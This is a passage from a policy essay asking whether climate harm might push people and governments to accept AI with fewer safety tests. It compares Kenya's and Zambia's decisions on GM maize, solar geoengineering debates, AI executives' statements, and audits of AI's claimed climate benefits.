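People know far more about AI, and in several rich countries they are becoming less positive about it. The share of Australians who think AI's potential benefits outweigh its risks fell from 45% in 2024 to 34% in 2026 (Lowy Institute, *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026).

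Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large surveys from 2024 to 2026, finds that majorities in most countries still think the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks, though nervousness is growing. Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans are less so. Southeast Asians also have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI. Their optimism may therefore come partly from confidence that AI will be kept under control, so it doesn't necessarily show that they would accept AI without controls.

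Pollsters seem to ask less often about the speed of development. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered US voters and about 120 AI experts whether to pause, slow down, maintain or accelerate AI progress. The voters wanted to go slower than the experts did. The survey is small and from one country, and AI has changed a lot since, but it suggests American voters were not pushing AI labs to move faster.

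A person whose climate worries make them favour risky AI would presumably have to think that AI helps with the climate. Americans mostly don't. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), they were nearly twice as likely to say that AI will do more to hurt the environment than to help it, and 72% were at least somewhat concerned about its environmental effects. AP-NORC's partner in the poll, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, adds in EPIC's *Americans' Attitudes and Actions on Climate Change* (2025) that people who had experienced extreme weather were more likely to support rules to cut emissions and money for adaptation. So the Americans who felt climate harm leaned towards the ordinary remedies. (The cause could run the other way, since people who already worry about the climate may be quicker to call a hot week extreme.)

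Climate benefits may not make people much more relaxed about AI's other drawbacks either. Vrain and Wilson (2026), in *Data concerns undermine AI applications for climate*, ran three studies with 2,078 people in Britain. Making people more aware of how AI tools collect data reduced their willingness to use tools that could help the climate, especially if they saw little personal advantage in them. However, the studies concerned privacy, a far less serious risk than extinction, and Britain has suffered less from climate change than many countries.

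### Comparing countries

No published survey seems to connect people's experience of climate harm with their willingness to accept risk from AI. Comparing countries is the obvious substitute and can look persuasive. For 14 of the countries they studied, Contzen and colleagues list the UN climate panel's figure for vulnerability to climate change and the share of people who told the World Values Survey that more emphasis on technology would be a good thing. The averages below come from that list.

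| Climate vulnerability | Countries | Think more emphasis on technology is good | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Nigeria | 84% | – |
| Medium | China, Iran, Mexico, Taiwan, Turkey | 74% | 55–93% |
| Low, or between low and very low | Argentina, Brazil, Kazakhstan, Russia, United States | 62% | 43–74% |
| Very low | Australia, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 51% | 48–57% |

People in more vulnerable countries like technology more, on average. But the top row is a single country, and the ranges overlap. The survey also covered technology in general and ran from 2017 to 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Climate worry is unlikely to be the main reason Nigerians like technology, since Pew found that fewer than half of them see climate change as a major threat to their country.

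The pattern may not hold for AI. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* describes a 2019 poll of 142 countries in which 49% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean expected AI to be mostly harmful, as did 47% in North America, 43% in Europe, 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia. The results for Latin America and North America were almost the same despite the regions' very different incomes. The poll's next edition, in 2021, found distrust in low-income regions and optimism in places with large technology industries, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*.

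Even a perfect correlation between climate vulnerability and AI optimism wouldn't show that one causes the other. Suppose that in every country 70% of adults under 40 and 40% of older adults are optimistic about AI, and that climate change has no influence on anyone's opinion. If 70% of adults in a vulnerable country were under 40, 61% of its adults would be optimistic. In a safer country where only 40% of adults were under 40, the figure would be 52%, and the nine-point gap would be due entirely to age.

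Income could produce the same misleading pattern. Poorer countries are generally more vulnerable to climate change, and people there may also welcome new technology because they hope it will make them richer. Brutschin and colleagues found that people in wealthier countries have less trust in industry and less faith in science to solve climate change, attitudes that would presumably affect their views of AI.

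Exposure to AI is a third possibility, though its effect is harder to predict. Vrain and Wilson found that people more familiar with AI saw less risk in it. Someone who has lost a job to AI or read about a serious accident might see more risk. Countries differ in both kinds of exposure for reasons that have little to do with floods or heat.

### The missing question

The 2021 poll asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. It also asked about the threat from climate change, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Leaders take heed your constituents are worried about climate change* compares those answers with the ones from 2023. An inexpensive first step would be to check whether people who feared climate change in 2021 were more hopeful about AI than less worried neighbours of the same age and income. Nobody seems to have published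 this comparison.

Comparing people's answers about climate change and AI would still be only a start, because some people worry about everything. They would call both dangerous, which could hide a real effect of climate worry on willingness to take risks with AI. People may also expect AI to help without accepting its risks.

A survey experiment would be better. The researchers would tell all respondents about an AI system that could cut flood deaths in their region but needs another year of safety tests, and give them the same estimate of the chance that it fails badly. They would randomly tell half of the respondents that severe floods there are likely every few years, and the other half that they are rare. They would then ask whether the government should use the system now or wait. Random assignment should give the two halves about the same mix of ages, incomes and levels of anxiety.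 With 1,000 people in each half, the researchers would usually be able to detect a difference of six or seven percentage points.

Such an experiment would also need a second question, about a system unrelated to the weather, such as one that processes tax returns. Using a flood system early when floods are likely is a sensible choice of the kind Bostrom's formula recommends. But if people who had just read about frequent floods also wanted to skip the tests on the tax system, climate fear would be making them careless about AI in general. To measure attitudes toward frontier AI, the researchers could add a standard question like the one in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which asks how strongly people oppose or support further development of AI.

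## Past cases: genetically modified crops in drought and solar geoengineering

Some governments have already had to decide on a contested technology while their people faced food shortages or a hotter climate. Kenya lifted a ban on genetically modified crops in 2022, during a severe drought. Zambia refused genetically modified food during a food crisis in 2002. Solar geoengineering is more dangerous than genetically modified crops, and no government has yet used it to cool the planet.

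Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Bt maize, the crop at the centre of the Kenyan dispute, makes proteins toxic to certain insects, such as stem borers.

Major scientific and regulatory bodies generally hold that the GM foods now on the market are safe to eat, according to Leny (2026), in *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs*. The World Health Organization is one of them, and the US National Academies of Sciences reached a similar conclusion in a long review in 2016. A minority of researchers disagree, and some objections are not about health, such as the fear that pollen from GM maize will spread into local varieties or that a few companies will control the seed. If the scientific bodies are right, neither country's choice involved a danger like that of an untested frontier AI system,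 but the two cases can still show whether an emergency makes a government relax its rules.

### Kenya lifts its ban

Kenya's Cabinet banned the import and open cultivation of GM crops in November 2012. The health minister had cited a French study that linked GM maize to cancer in rats, according to allAfrica's *Kenya Lifts Ban on Genetically Modified Crops After a Decade*. The journal retracted the study a year later, partly because the researchers had used too few rats, from a strain prone to tumours.

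When Kenya imposed the ban, it already had a Biosafety Act, passed in 2009, and a regulator, the National Biosafety Authority, to examine GM crops one at a time. The Cabinet meant the ban to last until experts had reviewed the health evidence. A taskforce finished that review in 2014, but the government never published the report.

By October 2022 the rains had failed for four seasons in a row, and about three million Kenyans faced famine. Reuters' *Kenya lifts ban on genetically modified crops in response to drought* (2022) calls the drought the region's worst in 40 years. World Weather Attribution, a group of climate scientists, later estimated that human-caused warming had made it about 100 times more likely. Three weeks into William Ruto's presidency, his Cabinet met to review the drought response in 23 counties and, at the same meeting, lifted the ban on genetically modified crops.

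Most of what followed happened in court. The dates below come mainly from two rulings published by Kenya Law, *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General & 3 others* (2023) and *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | Two research organisations apply to release a type of Bt maize |
| 3 October 2022 | The Cabinet lifts the ban |
| 12 October 2022 | The Biosafety Authority approves the maize |
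| 13 October 2022 | The first of at least four petitions against the Cabinet's decision reaches the courts |
| 15 December 2022 | The High Court extends a temporary freeze until it has heard expert witnesses |
| October 2023 | The environment court dismisses the Law Society's petition |
| November 2024 | The High Court strikes out the other petitions, which ends the freeze |
| March 2025 | The Court of Appeal orders a new freeze until it has heard an appeal |

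In September 2026 Kenya was in drought again and needed to import about two million tonnes of maize, but it still barred GM maize, according to Sihlobo (2026), in *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports*. Sihlobo has an interest in the outcome, as chief economist of a South African farm business group whose members would like to sell that maize. Four years after a president had announced the end of the ban, Sihlobo was still asking Kenya to lift it, which shows how little the announcement had achieved.

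### Did the drought loosen the rules?

The three tests for an early sign apply equally well to Kenya's decision, even though it wasn't about AI. The decision passes the first test because climate pressure was severe.

The second test is whether anyone shortened or dropped a normal check. Lifting the ban removed a check, but the regulator and its procedures stayed in place. The approval took only nine days, but the application was seven years old. The environment court found that the Authority had advertised the application and held a public meeting about it. The judge also ruled that nobody could start growing the maize without a separate environmental licence. It is fairer to say that the Cabinet removed an unusual obstacle and returned the decision to the ordinary system.

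The petitioners disagreed, arguing that the Cabinet had consulted nobody and had ignored evidence of risk. The environment court replied that the law didn't require the Cabinet to consult the public, and that the Cabinet hadn't consulted anyone before imposing the ban in 2012 either. This is a reasonable legal answer, but the petitioners still have a point. A government that took the 2012 ban seriously would have published the taskforce's report before acting on it, and a drought makes that step easier to skip.

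Other causes could also explain Kenya's decision to lift the ban. The US trade representative had criticised the ban earlier in 2022 for its effect on American exports and food aid, according to *Kenya 'effectively' lifts ban on genetically modified crops* (2022). The EastAfrican's *President Ruto unlocks GMO billions as Kenya okays biotech foods* (2022) describes the decision as worth billions to biotech firms. Food prices were rising fast, and a new president wanted to bring them down. Kenya had also been moving toward GM crops for years, and its Cabinet had approved GM cotton in 2019, well before the drought.

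The Cabinet's written statement cited the taskforce's recommendation and Kenya's treaty obligations as grounds for lifting the ban. The government could have cited both in 2014. The drought therefore explains why the government lifted the ban that week much better than it explains why the government wanted to lift it. Without the drought, the ban might have ended a year or two later, or a cautious minister might have kept it for another decade.

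The judges were much less hurried than the politicians. In 2022 the High Court cited the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protecting people from serious or irreversible harm. The Court of Appeal relied on it again in 2025, noting that the government's side had not disputed that GM crops are extremely difficult to remove once farmers are growing them, because the plants reproduce and cross with other varieties. The judges acknowledged that the technology might help with food shortages, but thought a delay of "a couple of months" was "well worth the wait", though the delay has turned out to be much longer.

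Kenyan officials have continued to cite climate change in support of genetically modified crops. KBC's *NBA tells court it is fully capable of regulating GMOs in Kenya* describes a separate case about another type of Bt maize, which the Authority approved in 2025. One of the Authority's directors told the High Court in Kisumu that biotechnology would help the country withstand climate change and population growth. He spent much of his testimony describing the laboratory, greenhouse and field tests that each crop has to pass, to argue that the technology was safe. The claim about AI instead requires officials to cite climate change as a reason to skip such tests.

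### Zambia refuses

In 2002, drought and failed harvests left roughly 14 million people in southern Africa short of food, including two to three million in Zambia. Bad weather was only one cause, and how much climate change contributed is unclear. The United States offered maize from its own stocks. About a third of American maize was genetically modified by then, and the American system did not keep it separate.

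President Levy Mwanawasa refused the maize in August, saying that hunger was no reason to feed his people "poison". UN agencies, including the World Health Organization and the World Food Programme, responded that Americans ate the same maize and that it was unlikely to harm anyone. Mwanawasa then sent Zambian scientists to South Africa, Europe and the United States to investigate. They came back unconvinced that the maize was safe, and in October the government confirmed its refusal.

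Officials gave three main reasons. Zambians eat far more maize than Americans do, so a small health risk could matter more. Farmers might plant some of the grain, which could then cross with local varieties. Zambia also exported food to Europe, where shoppers disliked GM products and the European Union had in effect stopped approving new GM crops, so farmers could lose customers if their crops were contaminated.

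The World Food Programme had to move the rejected maize out of the country and find other supplies. Hungry villagers broke into at least one store of the maize. The mass starvation that some had predicted did not happen, partly because other food arrived, and the next harvest was good. Zambia passed a biosafety law in 2007.

Kenya and Zambia both had hungry populations but made opposite decisions about much the same crop, and several differences between them probably mattered. Kenya had a regulator that could examine each product, whereas Zambia in 2002 had no biosafety law and could only accept or reject the shipment. Kenya's main foreign critic was the United States, which wanted the ban lifted, while Zambia worried about European buyers who wanted no GM food. Zambia also had another source of food. If the World Food Programme had told Mwanawasa that the American maize was the only food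 available, he would have found it much harder to keep refusing it.

The Zambian case also shows that it can be hard to tell which choice is riskier. Turning away food during a shortage risks people's lives, but Mwanawasa presented it as the safe option because he was worried about poisoning and lost exports. A flood agency that buys an untested AI system as a precaution could make the opposite mistake, overlooking the risks of adopting a new technology.

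Some of Zambia's neighbours, including Zimbabwe and Mozambique, accepted the maize mostly on condition that it was ground into meal first, so that nobody could plant it. This addressed the risk of GM plants spreading without keeping food from anyone. A government under pressure might well choose a similar compromise instead of dropping its safety trial, such as an AI system that recommends when to open a dam's gates but leaves an engineer to open them.

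These two famous cases were chosen because they ended differently, so they can't show how often droughts change policy. The evidence from other countries is also unclear. Leny lists Zimbabwe among the countries that still ban GM imports, while Sihlobo describes it as letting GM maize in. It would be more informative to count how many of the African countries that had a severe food shortage after 1996, when large-scale GM farming began, relaxed their rules, tightened them or did neither. Nobody seems to have done this to study the effect of climate pressure.

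### How cooling the planet could go wrong

The best-known form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would spray a substance such as sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight into space. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. The method would probably be cheap and quick compared with replacing the world's power stations and cars. But it would change rainfall patterns, and it would not remove the carbon dioxide that is making the oceans more acidic.

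The particles fall out of the air within a few years, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If the flights stopped, the warming that the particles had prevented would arrive quickly, which researchers call termination shock. Suppose greenhouse gases would have warmed the planet by 3 °C and injection had held the rise to 1.5 °C. After a sudden stop, most of the other 1.5 °C could arrive within a decade or two, compared with more than 50 years at the present rate of warming. Farmers would have trouble knowing what to plant, because the right crop for a region would keep changing.

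*A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) describes a buffer of several months after the flights stop, during which restarting them would prevent termination shock. Any competent government would restart them, so the shock would occur only if something kept every capable country from flying for longer than that.

In a 2013 paper, Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described how this could happen in a scenario they call a double catastrophe. A war or pandemic disrupts society so badly that the injections stop, and the rapid warming then hits people who are still struggling to recover from the first disaster. Baum thinks the combination could lead to human extinction.

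The danger grows the longer the injections have to continue. Baum cites an estimate that the chance of nuclear war is between 0.1% and 1% a year. If that stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war would be between 10% and 63% over a century, and between 26% and 95% over three centuries. Global warming could last for centuries or millennia, and although not every nuclear war would stop the injections, other disasters could also stop them. Tang and Kemp consider a solar storm like the one in 1859, which could cut electricity for months, about as long as the buffer lasts.

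Tang and Kemp doubt that the particles' direct effects on nature could cause a global catastrophe, at least if the cooling were limited, although they don't rule out an unforeseen tipping point. They also see little chance that injection would set off other disasters, except a large war. They worry most that termination shock could make any other catastrophe much deadlier.

An injection programme would therefore be an existential risk factor even if it worked perfectly for a hundred years. Baum concludes that if civilisation could survive ordinary warming but would collapse if the injections suddenly stopped, it should refuse the technology however painful the warming became. His conclusion depends on giving great weight to the long-term future. Someone who counted only people alive today, as Bostrom does in his model of AI, might start the injections and leave later generations to keep them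 going.

### The lesser evil

Supporters of research into solar geoengineering often make an argument that closely resembles the case for rushing advanced AI. Paul Crutzen, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, gave it great prominence in 2006, when he called for research on sulphur injection because efforts to cut emissions had been so disappointing. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner laid out the reasoning in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), in order to criticise it. In outline, it goes like this:

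1. Cutting emissions would be the best policy, but governments have made little progress and this seems unlikely to change.
2. At some point, people may therefore have to choose between catastrophic climate change and geoengineering.
3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad.
4. People can't make that choice unless researchers have studied the technology beforehand.
5. So research should start now.

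The conclusion is modest, since it supports only research. Gardiner first objects that the argument treats the failure to cut emissions as a fact of nature. People who would rely on it are often citizens of the countries that are failing, and they could still do better. He also thinks they have reason to distrust themselves and to give the argument extra scrutiny, because it is so convenient for them. Research is cheap and lets the present generation feel that it has done something, while people in the future face the danger.

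A second group of objections concerns what the argument leaves out. It doesn't compare geoengineering with other ways to prepare for a climate emergency and help the people who may face one, such as a very large programme on clean energy or a commitment to take in refugees. It also assumes that politics will improve when geoengineering begins. The governments that couldn't agree to burn less coal would have to agree on how cool the planet should be, and then keep the aircraft flying through every recession and change of leader. Tang and Kemp similarly write that governance would have to be nearly perfect for several decades.

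Gardiner also argues that a serious wrong can remain even when people choose the lesser evil. A parent who has gambled away the family's savings may be right to sell the house, but the children still have a complaint. Similarly, a generation that causes a climate emergency and hands its successors a dangerous remedy owes them more than the remedy.

These objections don't show that injection would be worse than the warming in a real emergency. If harvests had failed on three continents and cooling the planet by a degree would save 50 million people, Gardiner's points about blame would be a poor reason to refuse. The objections are stronger against people who cite a future emergency to justify what they want to do today. Tang and Kemp say comparing injection with climate change has historically been a rhetorical device for justifying injection.

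The history supports some of this suspicion. *Geoengineering* (Wagner, 2021) describes a 1965 scientific report to US President Lyndon Johnson that suggested making the Earth more reflective as the only response to warming and did not mention burning less fuel. There was no climate emergency in 1965. In 2008 the American politician Newt Gingrich promoted geoengineering as an alternative to a climate bill that he opposed. In both cases people were attracted to a technology that seemed to make hard changes unnecessary, rather than driven by desperation.

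It is less clear whether ordinary people respond in the same way. Wagner describes an experiment by Christine Merk and two colleagues, who paid about 600 participants and let them spend some of the money on offsetting carbon emissions. People who had read about solar geoengineering spent no less than the others, and may have spent more. One explanation is that climate change seems more serious when people hear that scientists are considering something so drastic. If people react similarly to AI, hearing that only a dangerous superintelligence can fix the climate might make them want to cut emissions faster.

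### Money, experiments and bans

If climate pressure made governments and investors accept dangerous technologies, the effect should appear early in solar geoengineering, because its only purpose is to reduce climate harm.

Solar geoengineering has started to attract private money. Stardust Solutions, which has offices in Israel and the United States, raised $60 million in October 2025, far more than any earlier company in the field. It is developing its own reflective particle and hopes that governments will hire it to cool the climate. Make Sunsets, a much smaller American company, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. It releases far too little of the gas to affect the climate.

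Make Sunsets comes closest to the behaviour that the claim about AI predicts. Its founders cited the urgency of climate change and launched their first balloons in Mexico in 2022 without asking the government. But Mexico had no rule against the launches, and the company also wanted to sell credits. Governments became stricter in response. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in 2025.

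Public research into solar geoengineering is growing, and it faces more checks than most laboratory work. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, announced a programme worth about £57 million that includes a few small outdoor experiments. Researchers have to publish an environmental assessment and consult local people before any outdoor test. In 2024 Harvard University ended a planned balloon experiment. Its team had wanted to test the balloon's equipment over Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles, but called off the flight after objections from the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people.

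In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of substances to change the weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law makes it a crime with a fine of up to $100,000. The state passed it less than a year after Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit its coast, so recent climate harm evidently didn't make its politicians keen on a technology meant to reduce such harm. Much of the support for these laws came from people who believe that the white trails behind aircraft contain secret chemicals, and caution about termination shock was not the main motive.

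Other opponents have thought more about the risks. Hundreds of academics have signed a 2022 call for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. In December 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on its use. African environment ministers also called for a non-use agreement in 2025. In the surveys, by contrast, people in poorer and more vulnerable countries were the most willing to support the technology. Ministers in a threatened country can oppose a technology that the public supports, so a rise in public support for risky AI might change policy very little.

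Overall, this evidence weighs against the claim. Climate pressure has brought money and researchers into the field, but governments have mostly responded by adding restrictions. The evidence is limited, though, because no government has yet faced the situation Baum calls the great downside dilemma. He wrote in 2014 that warming was not yet bad enough to make injection worth the risk. A country that had just lost a million people to a heatwave might disagree. Wagner expects that someone will eventually use the technology, because it is cheap enough for one country to act alone.

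### How far the comparison with AI goes

The closest parallel with AI is in the reasoning. Someone who says that only advanced AI can repair the climate is making the lesser-evil argument about a different technology, and most of Gardiner's objections apply. Governments could still cut emissions. People who make the argument may benefit from it, particularly if they own shares in an AI company. The politics wouldn't become easier either, since countries that can't agree on how to divide emissions cuts would have to agree on who controls a superintelligence.

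These technologies can also be hard to reverse. The Kenyan judges intervened partly because no one can recall a crop once its seeds have spread. The same is true of an AI model once its developer has let people download it. Solar geoengineering is reversible in principle, but stopping it suddenly could be worse than never having started. Societies could come to depend on AI in a similar way. Baum discusses a film in which people can shut down a dangerous AI only by giving up the internet. If a country used AI to run its power grid, food deliveries and flood defences, a war that destroyed its data centres would take those away when people needed them most.

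The motives are very different, however. Almost nobody would put particles in the stratosphere if the planet weren't warming, but companies would still build AI because customers pay for it, and governments would still support it because they want economic and military power. AI is also already used in offices, hospitals and armies, so there is no single moment when a government decides whether to begin. Solar geoengineering is still limited to small experiments, and opponents can stop a project by objecting to one balloon test.

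Injecting particles into the stratosphere would cool the planet within a year or so, and scientists know roughly why. AI, by contrast, is not a climate technology. Advanced AI might help by designing better batteries or finding cheaper ways to capture carbon, but someone would still have to build them. A minister desperate to stop the next heatwave has little reason to expect a more capable language model to do it in time.

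This difference can be read in two ways. Solar geoengineering offers the most direct relief, so it should be the easiest case for the claim, yet governments have held back. On that reading, climate pressure would have even less effect on AI. But solar geoengineering also has no large industry, hardly any customers and no army that depends on it, so climate pressure has been the only force behind it. AI has powerful supporters who want to move fast for other reasons, and climate pressure would only need to weaken the remaining resistance.

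Kenya looks more like the second situation. Seed companies, American trade officials and a new president all had reasons to want the ban lifted, and the drought gave them an opportunity. If climate disasters work this way, they would matter most where an AI company or ministry already has a plan waiting, such as an automated welfare system that a regulator has held up for two years. The disaster would determine when the plan went ahead and provide the public justification for it. The disaster's influence would also be very hard to detect with the three tests, because another cause would always be present.

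Courts can still slow such a decision. In Kenya, opponents filed their first petition ten days after the announcement, and judges twice suspended the decision. The petitions relied mainly on constitutional rights, so similar petitions might be possible in a country with no law on AI. They wouldn't help where citizens can't challenge the government on such grounds, or where judges won't suspend a decision while they hear the case.

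## What AI executives and governments say about climate as a reason for speed

People who want to speed up AI development for the sake of the climate have little reason to hide it, because saving the climate sounds better than making money. Public statements are therefore a good place to look for the lesser-evil argument. Several AI industry leaders have come close to making it, but their remarks mean something different in the context of the questions they were answering.

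### Four executives

When TIME asked Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis to describe the best outcome AGI could bring, he mentioned cures for diseases and new sources of energy, then turned to the climate (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He thinks only more technology will solve the problem, because "I don't think we're going to get collective action together quick enough". He said he would be very worried about society if he didn't know that something as transformative as AI was coming, and he compared AI to the cavalry.

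This is close to Baum's great downside dilemma. Hassabis thinks the ordinary remedy is failing, and he says in the same interview that advanced AI carries significant risk. He wants international standards for how companies build and use AI, and wants researchers to measure the danger and deal with it in advance. He doesn't conclude that laboratories should test less. When Perrigo asked what keeps him awake at night, he named the lack of international cooperation on such standards.

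Hassabis's position has a weakness that Gardiner also found in the case for geoengineering. He doubts that countries will cooperate soon enough to cut emissions, yet his hopes for safe AI depend on countries and rival companies cooperating within perhaps five to ten years. Cooperation on AI may be easier, since far fewer companies and governments would have to agree. Still, his doubts about climate cooperation give him less reason to expect the AI standards he wants.

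Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was blunter at an event in October 2024. According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, the interviewer asked whether the industry could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep pace with climate goals. Schmidt answered that the world would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it". He said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than hold AI back and have the problem regardless. He had also said that AI's needs would swamp any savings from better batteries and power lines, and that conservation would not be enough, so he was rejecting a limit on electricity use. He called AI an "alien intelligence" that people don't understand and may misuse, but he didn't discuss how long anyone should test it.

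In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, presents a repaired climate as a benefit of AI but not as a reason to hurry. He mentions the climate only briefly, listing "fixing the climate" with founding a space colony and discovering all of physics as triumphs that will eventually become commonplace. He argues for building more chips and power plants because AI would otherwise be scarce, people might fight wars over it, and it would mostly serve the rich.

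Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, made the most recent statement in September 2026. Infobae's *CEO de Nvidia, Jensen Huang, cree que la IA hará que usemos* (2026) reports that he told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI would need fossil fuels for several years because there isn't enough sustainable energy. He compared this to surgery, in which doctors must hurt patients to save them. In the longer run, he thinks AI is the best chance of a turning point on climate change, because its demand for power will bring investment into clean energy. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* quotes his advice to "lean into AI".

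Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that in the same interview Huang told companies not to release products that aren't ready. He said that if laboratories really can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also supported outside safety auditors, and said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into checking its designs, while most AI laboratories put 80% into making their systems more capable. 冷眸 (2026), in *黄仁勋最新访谈*, summarises the interview for Chinese readers and adds that Huang wants the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety, since an unsafe system in either country would harm everyone.

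Huang supports auditors for AI, and in June he told the Associated Press that AI needs some government regulation and safety standards, as Boak (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*. TechRadar's *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview* therefore seems to go too far in placing him firmly on the side of rapid AI development with little or no regulation. Still, Huang dismisses Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who puts the chance that AI destroys society at about 10%, as unscientific and irresponsible. Because Huang seems to think the danger is small, he can justify speed without appealing to a climate emergency.

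Huang even blames concern about the climate for slowing AI down. He told Klein that the United States had become so caught up in climate change and sustainable energy that it failed to plan enough power generation. In the June interview, he based his case for AI on economic growth, scientific breakthroughs, factory jobs and competition with China.

### The argument in steps

Put together, these remarks suggest an argument that none of the four men has stated in full:

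1. Climate change will do great harm.
2. Governments won't cooperate quickly enough to prevent it with the technology they have.
3. Advanced AI will probably lead to technology that can.
4. People will build and use that technology in time.
5. Restricting AI would delay this by long enough to matter.
6. So nobody should restrict AI.

Few people who follow the subject would dispute the harm. The claim about governments is partly right. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, projections of warming by 2100 under existing policies were around 3 to 3.5 °C. They are now around 2.8 °C, which is real progress but too little. Much of it came from cheap solar panels and batteries. Hassabis treats technology and collective action as alternatives, but governments subsidised these technologies for years before they became cheap.

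The central empirical question is whether AI will supply the missing technology, and there is little evidence on it. Getting the technology adopted is a separate problem. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, concluded in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that nothing currently ensures that even existing AI tools will be widely adopted. The obstacles it lists include missing data, a shortage of skills and poor digital infrastructure. A more capable model would remove some of these obstacles, but grid operators would still have to agree to share their data.

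### Checking the claimed benefits

The energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, examined 154 claims that some use of AI cuts greenhouse gas emissions. He took them from eight prominent reports, articles and web pages, and recorded the strongest evidence that each one cited:

| Evidence cited | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic research | 26% |
| Corporate publications | 29% |
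| News media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Joshi traced some of the claims to their sources. Google said that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030, and its staff repeated this for years, including in advice to the European Union. The figure came from a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from experience with its own clients. Google also wrote that a tool for mapping rooftops would help its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, but that number includes emissions avoided by solar panels that people would have installed without the tool. Even the IEA's report, which cites many academic papers, includes an unsupported estimate that AI can prevent half of all construction waste. It took the estimate from the website of a cost-estimating company that offers no evidence for it.

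Joshi also sorted the claims by type of AI. All but four concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as a program that predicts the wind or spots regrowing vegetation in satellite images. The other four concerned general chatbots and similar tools, and all came from one Microsoft document published in 2023. He found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

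This matters more for safety than the missing citations do, because if the climate benefits come from narrow tools, a government can have them without accepting any risk from frontier models. Joshi quotes the computer scientist David Rolnick, who distinguishes the AI that helps the climate from the AI that uses most of the energy and says "we can have the former without the latter".

The review has several limits. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) says that a group of environmental organisations commissioned it, and its headline calls 74% of the claims "unproven". That figure is the share of claims that cited no published academic research, and a claim can be true without a citation. Four of the eight sources came from Microsoft and two were chapters of the same IEA report, so the sample is weak evidence of what laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic claim.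 Joshi also counted generative models as traditional if they did a narrow job, such as proposing new chemical structures. Such models are much closer than chatbots to what Hassabis hopes for.

The largest gap is that Joshi collected claims about tools that companies already had or expected soon, while Hassabis is talking about future systems that can do original science. Joshi's review can't refute Hassabis's prediction, but it does show that the industry has often overstated what AI does for the climate, which is a reason to trust its predictions less.

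Joshi left mathematical models of AI's benefits out of his review, including two prominent ones. The IEA estimated that existing AI applications could save about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 billion tonnes emitted by data centres' electricity use. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They assume that AI gets more power out of wind and solar farms and speeds up the switch to meat substitutes and cleaner cars. The second assumption is shakier because it depends on what people want to eat.

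These estimates allow a rough test of the claim that delay would matter. Climate scientists' central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. The last column below shows the extra warming if the savings arrived one year later. Neither the IEA nor Stern and colleagues made this calculation, which treats all greenhouse gases as carbon dioxide.

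| What AI achieves | Tonnes saved per year | Extra warming from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| IEA's estimate | 1.4 billion | 0.0006 °C |
| Stern and colleagues' estimate | 3.2–5.4 billion | 0.001–0.002 °C |
| Invented case: AI ends all carbon dioxide emissions at once | about 42 billion | 0.02 °C |

Even in the invented case, which no one expects, waiting a year adds about a fiftieth of a degree of warming. If we scale down the death rates that Carleton and colleagues project, that warming would still cause something like 20,000 to 40,000 extra heat deaths a year late in the century, or two to four million if that continued for a hundred years. An AI that powerful could presumably prevent many of those deaths in other ways.

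If nobody cut emissions in the meantime, waiting ten years would add about 0.2 °C of warming, and waiting a century would add nearly 2 °C. The climate argument for speed therefore has some force against a permanent ban on advanced AI, but very little against an extra year of testing.

### From electricity to safety tests

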